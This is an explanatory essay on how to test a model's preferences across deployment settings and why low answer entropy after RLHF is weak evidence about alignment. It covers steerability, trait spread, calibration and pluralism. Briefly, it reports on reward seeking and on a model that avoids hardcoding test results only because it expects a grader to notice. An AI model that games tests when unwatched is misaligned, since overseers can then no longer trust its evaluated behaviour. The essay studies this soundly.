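In the full test, the investigator keeps the two tasks fixed and varies the role, the system prompt, the language and the length of the conversation. Some of these changes can also alter the tasks. If a deployment lets the model run code, it can do all ten conversions with a single command. If the question is in Spanish, the prompt should still ask for the metaphors in English, because writing them in Spanish is a different task.

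Four roles, three system prompts, three languages and three conversation lengths make 108 combinations, which require 21,600 answers at 100 in each order. Changing one feature at a time from a common starting point needs only ten settings and 2,000 answers. However, it would miss a preference that changes only when features occur together, such as a particular role and a long conversation, so a few combined settings are worth adding.

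The table gives invented results for seven settings, with 200 answers in each.

| Setting | Metaphors chosen |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 90% |
| System prompt for a hotel's help desk | 88% |
| System prompt for a weather service | 35% |
| Playing a lighthouse keeper | 84% |
| Question in Spanish, work in English | 86% |
| After 20 messages about a coding problem | 89% |
| After 20 messages about the model's own nature | 71% |

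The range is more informative than the average, because the investigator could raise the average by adding more help desks. Even if the true rate were 88% everywhere, sampling variation would make the highest and lowest of seven results differ by about six percentage points on average. The fall to 71% is too large for sampling variation to explain, although the model still chose the metaphors most of the time.

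The weather service is different because the model may treat the conversions as more useful there. The investigator can tell the model that the service has already converted its temperatures and that neither task will affect its work. If the model then goes back to choosing the metaphors nearly 90% of the time, it was responding to a reason, and the preference survives. If the rate stays at 35%, the preference doesn't hold in that deployment.

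An investigator making a claim only about the Assistant could report that it chose metaphors in 71% to 90% of answers in every setting where neither task was more useful. A claim about the weights would require testing many more roles than one lighthouse keeper, including some whose values differ sharply from the Assistant's.

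## What low entropy after RLHF means for alignment

People draw conclusions about alignment from narrow answer distributions. A model is aligned, roughly, if it does what its developers and users intend, even in situations nobody tested. If a model gives almost the same answer every time after RLHF, one observer may conclude that it has firm values, that training instilled the intended values, or that it will behave reliably. Another may conclude that it has lost a legitimate diversity of views. Low entropy alone isn't enough to establish any of these conclusions.

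Entropy doesn't show which answer a distribution favours. A model that forges a medical certificate 99 times in 100 has the same entropy as one that refuses 99 times in 100. Anyone who cites low entropy as evidence about alignment should also report which answer the model favours.

### Firm values

A model can give the same default answer 99 times in 100 and drop it after one sentence is added to the prompt. Even if such consistent answers show a strong lean, inferring firm values from them means assuming that the lean will hold up when a prompt pushes the other way.

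*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) measures default collapse and steerability separately. Default collapse means that a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective. The paper tests steerability by telling the model to answer from a stated perspective. For example, an assistant may recommend recipes with animal products by default, but it should stop when it learns that the user is vegan.

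The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question has two reasonable answers, one for each pole of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained twelve copies of a model, one for each pole of the six dimensions, and left all questions about work and family out of the training. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama-3.1.

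They then tested the copies on new questions, with the options in both orders. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed instructions toward both poles. In a separate recognition test, the model had to pick the answer that matched a stated pole. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1. The free-text scores run from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the trained or requested pole.

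| Measure | Before training | After SFT | After extra recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions whose default answer is the trained pole | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Questions on which the model follows both instructions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Questions on which it recognises both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Default in free text | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Following instructions in free text | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

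The collapse carried over to the topics left out of training. After SFT, the trained pole was the default on 99% of work questions and 99% of family questions. These percentages count the questions on which the trained pole is the more probable answer, so they don't measure entropy. A model that gave that pole a 51% probability on every question would score 100%.

A model that almost always takes one side by default may still readily take the other when steered, so a narrow default doesn't show that a preference is firm. The DPO results are the clearest evidence of this. The models' default answers collapsed almost completely to one side at every KL weight, but steerability stayed above 80% with a weight of 2 and fell below 25% with a weight of 0.05.

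The RLHF results are less consistent. The trained pole was the default on 52% of questions at a KL weight of 0.2, 90% at 0.02, and between 86% and 96% at smaller weights. On multiple-choice questions, steerability fell faster when the KL weight was smaller. In free text, the loss depended instead on how long the models were trained, and copies with a weight of 0.1 ended less steerable (4.3) than copies with a weight of 0.001 (5.4). The multiple-choice figures are also uncertain, because the RLHF models put on average only 13% to 41% of their probability on the two answer letters.

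### Why steering fails

A model may ignore every instruction to take the other side because it can't recognise that side's answer, not because it has firm values. A person with firm collectivist values can still say which answer an individualist would give. After SFT, Llama-3.1 usually couldn't identify the matching answer, and when it failed to do so, it rarely followed the instruction. A firm value is a more plausible explanation for the smaller group of questions on which a model recognised the requested answer but still didn't give it.

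The failure also depended partly on the format. When the trained models were asked to argue for the opposite pole in their own words, their average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which was still on the requested side of neutral. Late in training, models that chose the trained answer on almost every multiple-choice question could still argue for the opposite answer.

Dierking and colleagues then gave the SFT models extra training on recognition questions alone, without any instructions to take a side. After only a few updates, steerability returned to at least 77% in all twelve copies, and ten of them kept the trained default on at least 92% of questions. This suggests that the ability survived SFT but became hard to reach. But the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the improvement may have come from practice on a closely related task.

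In a smaller experiment with political survey questions, SFT toward one group's positions lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so poor recognition can't explain every loss of steerability. Each configuration had only one training run, and the training was deliberately one-sided, so the figures aren't an estimate of how much steerability commercial models have lost.

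### The intended values

Training can make a model consistent in ways the reward didn't specify, so consistent behaviour after training doesn't show that the model learned what its developers wanted. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) started with versions of Qwen3-4B that wrote mathematical solutions in five languages about equally often, then rewarded only correct answers. The model concentrated on Chinese for school problems and on Spanish for competition problems. One language may have led to slightly more correct answers, but the researchers hadn't set out to teach the model to prefer it.

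*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates one way this can happen. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but another trait still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and rarer when the correlation was negative. A boastful tone could spread in the same way if the more accurate answers in training also tended to be more boastful.

Chance can also affect which values a model ends up expressing. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained the small model Qwen3.5-2B 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, and let it choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. The resulting personas differed widely, and included one that professed love for the universe and another that was a Party loyalist. Most were fairly consistent across questions, so a test of consistency alone would have supported incompatible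 sets of values. This was a toy project with an unusual reward, and it doesn't show that the results of ordinary RLHF vary this much.

Even when low-entropy behaviour is what the developers intended, the model may produce it for the wrong reason. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that could cheat on a programming task by writing the expected test results into its code, but solves the task properly because it reasons that a grader would probably notice. In monitored tests, its behaviour might have zero entropy and be what the developers wanted, but it might still cheat when it expects no check.

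It isn't clear how often training produces models like this. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that later checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3 sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. vigji (2026) tried to replicate this result with Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect.

### Predicting which traits spread

A developer wants to know which traits further training will make more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that cause such changes. A simpler equation in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) helps show what this kind of approach can add to an entropy measurement.

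Suppose a share p of the model's outputs have a trait, and those outputs earn g more reward on average than the rest. Outputs with the trait then earn (1 − p)g more than the overall average, and outputs without it earn pg less. As in Sinha and colleagues' model of competing answers, each group's share of the outputs multiplies its advantage, so the log-odds of the trait change at the rate

k[p(1 − p)g + (1 − p)pg] = 2kgp(1 − p)

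where k is a constant of the training method.

The sampled distribution gives a trait's prevalence, p, but not its reward advantage, g. If two traits each appear in 10% of outputs and training rewards one and penalises the other, the first can become more common and the second rarer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that the model's behaviour after SFT helped predict its behaviour after reinforcement learning, but some behaviours became much more or less common. Predictions that used both prevalence and reward advantage were more accurate.

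In the equation, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when half the outputs have a trait, but only about 0.01 when 1% or 99% do. If k and g stay the same, a rewarded trait takes about eight times as long to reach 50% from 1% as from 10%. If training penalises the trait instead, falling from 99% to 50% takes as long as rising from 1% to 50%. When entropy is low, further reinforcement learning on the same prompts should therefore change the model slowly at first, whether the concentrated trait is good or bad. SFT doesn't have this limit because developers supply the answers, which may be why recognition training worked so quickly.

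Reinforcement learning can amplify existing differences in a model's traits, a pattern that Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls "rich-get-richer". At the extreme, a trait that never appears can't spread, as the hitchhiking simulation confirmed.

More varied training might not solve the problem. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, because reasoning about what will earn reward could help on every task, while a habit suited to one kind of task is reinforced only on that kind of task. In the toy model, enough diversity let reward-seeking dominate even when it was very rare at the start.

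Apollo Research's framework should be useful to developers who can label a trait in training outputs and measure the pressures on it. An outside investigator who has only the final distribution can't use the framework to predict which concentrated traits will spread. Even a developer who correctly predicts how common a trait will become in training still has to find out what the model does outside training.

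### Reliable behaviour

If a model gives good answers in every test, it seems natural to expect good behaviour after release. But a test can rule out only behaviour that is common enough to appear in it. If the true rate of bad outputs is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% with 300 draws gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If 300 draws contain no bad output, the true rate could still be about 1 in 100. At that rate, a model that has a million conversations a day would produce 10,000 bad outputs a day. The upper limit after n clean draws is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean draws. Entropy is no more sensitive to rare bad outputs, since a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 conversations and otherwise gives a single answer has an entropy of only 0.011 bits.

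How the investigator allocates the draws also matters. Suppose a model always misbehaves on 1% of prompts and never on the others, so its entropy is zero on every prompt.

| Design with 300 draws | Chance of missing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| One random prompt, 300 times | 99% |
| Ten random prompts, 30 times each | 90% |
| 300 random prompts, once each | 5% |

It is therefore better to use the draws on new prompts. Even then, the 1% limit applies only to the kind of prompts in the sample, so a test of single questions sets no limit on the rate of misbehaviour in long tasks with tools.

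*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why good behaviour on trained prompts may not carry over to other prompts. In its economic model, an agent follows its training in the situations it was trained on and acts on its own bias everywhere else. Training can shift this bias, but perhaps only partly, so the agent could behave perfectly in every trained situation and still keep much of its original bias.

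In the basic case, the best training over-corrects. A company that wants moderately cautious employees might train them to be very cautious in a few situations, so that enough caution carries over to the rest. Tests in those few situations would then be especially misleading, because the employees would be more cautious there than anywhere else. If the trainer plans for worse cases, it can instead be best to under-correct or not train at all.

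Concentration sometimes carries over to new topics and to free text, as it did in Dierking and colleagues' experiments. Their questions were well suited to this because training and testing involved the same cultural value. The results make it reasonable to expect some carry-over, but a developer still has to measure it for each behaviour.

### Calibration

For factual questions, reliability also includes how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% probability, about 80% are correct. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that, on a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 points afterwards.

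Narrowing can make a model's sampled answers more accurate and its probabilities less calibrated. Suppose a model gives 70% to one of two answers on every question, and that answer is correct on 70% of questions. The model is calibrated, and a sampled answer is correct 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If training triples the log-odds, the favoured answer gets 93% but is still correct on only 70% of questions, so the model is overconfident by 23 percentage points. Sampled answers are now correct 67% of the time, because the model produces the favoured answer more often.

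GPT-4's result concerned the probabilities of answer letters. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models are calibrated over meanings, grouping differently worded answers much as semantic entropy does. Base models were well calibrated on open-ended questions, although they weren't trained for this. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke the calibration, and so did reasoning before answering.

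How often a post-trained model repeats an answer is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that the answer is correct. A question about values may have no correct answer, and calibration is then meaningless unless the investigator names something to compare the model with, such as the split of opinion in a population.

### Legitimate diversity

When a question has one right answer, narrowing the range of answers a model gives is usually an improvement. On school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's base model was right on 56% of single attempts and the final Think model on 93%. Every version they tested solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so much of the gain came from giving correct answers more reliably rather than from learning to solve new problems. Narrowing is also an improvement on some questions of conduct. For example, a model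 asked to forge a medical certificate should refuse every time.

The argument from pluralism concerns questions on which people reasonably disagree. To demonstrate that post-training removed legitimate diversity, an investigator must show that the earlier model gave other answers, that those answers were acceptable, and that the new model no longer gives them when the context calls for them.

Some evidence supports the first two points. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, the Think line lost 78% of the base model's diversity of meaning, more than its average loss. But the Think model's answers still often contradicted one another, and Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected several points of view or incoherence.

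Training can also erase disagreement among the people who supply the comparisons, so that a substantial minority has almost no effect on the default. Dierking and colleagues simulated such disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the RLHF training questions. At the smallest KL weight, the majority's pole became the default on 93% of new questions with 25% of the answers reversed, about the same as with none reversed (92%). With 45% reversed, it became the default on 70%.

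The third point matters most, because a more varied default isn't necessarily better for users. Suppose 60% of users want blunt criticism of their writing and 40% want gentle criticism. A model that is always blunt suits 60% of them, while one that picks at random in the same proportions suits only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). A steerable model can suit everyone who says what they want, whatever its default. A varied default is more valuable when people can't or don't say what they want, or when a model that always takes one side of a public dispute would reach millions of people.

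### Training toward a chosen mix

To protect some spread, Dierking and colleagues propose adding a target mix of perspectives to the usual RLHF objective. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained, starting) − w × KL(current mix, target mix)

where β is the usual KL weight and w is the weight on the new penalty. For two perspectives, the optimum is

trained log-odds = (β × RLHF log-odds + w × target log-odds) / (β + w)

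Suppose ordinary RLHF would produce a 99–1 split, the target is 60–40 and β is 0.05. If w is also 0.05, the split is about 92–8. If w is 0.45, it is about 70–30. Within each perspective, the answers keep the same relative probabilities as under ordinary RLHF, so the model can still favour the better-written ones.

The new penalty also limits how far a reward gap can shift the log-odds. In ordinary RLHF, a gap of 0.3 with a β of 0.01 shifts them by 30, enough to practically eliminate the less rewarded perspective. With w at 1, the same gap shifts them by at most 0.3, however small β becomes, which would turn a 60–40 target into about 67–33.

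The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses a language model to rate each answer on a seven-point scale between the poles. Dierking and colleagues tried it in two runs, each of which rewarded one pole of one dimension and set a target mix for another dimension. In the first run, the rewarded pole's share of the default rose from 43% to 97%, while the distance from the target mix on the other dimension (KL divergence) fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the share rose from 82% to 91% and the distance fell from 1.12 to 0.67. They have not yet tested whether the method preserves steerability.

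Kulkarni and colleagues use a similar method, which gives extra reward to categories that appear less often than the target requires. They point out that rewarding higher entropy alone can restore spread but can't produce a chosen mix. But their method can't directly reward a category that is missing from a group of sampled answers. With groups of 16, as in their mathematics experiments, a perspective with a probability of 1% would be missing from 85% of groups. Matching therefore works best before a perspective has nearly disappeared.

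Stance-distribution matching compares the target with the mix of stances across all relevant prompts, not prompt by prompt. Dierking and colleagues consider this more natural, because what matters in use is how often each perspective appears overall. A model could meet such a target with zero entropy on every prompt, by always taking one side on some questions and the other side on the rest. Everyone who asked the same question would then get the same view.
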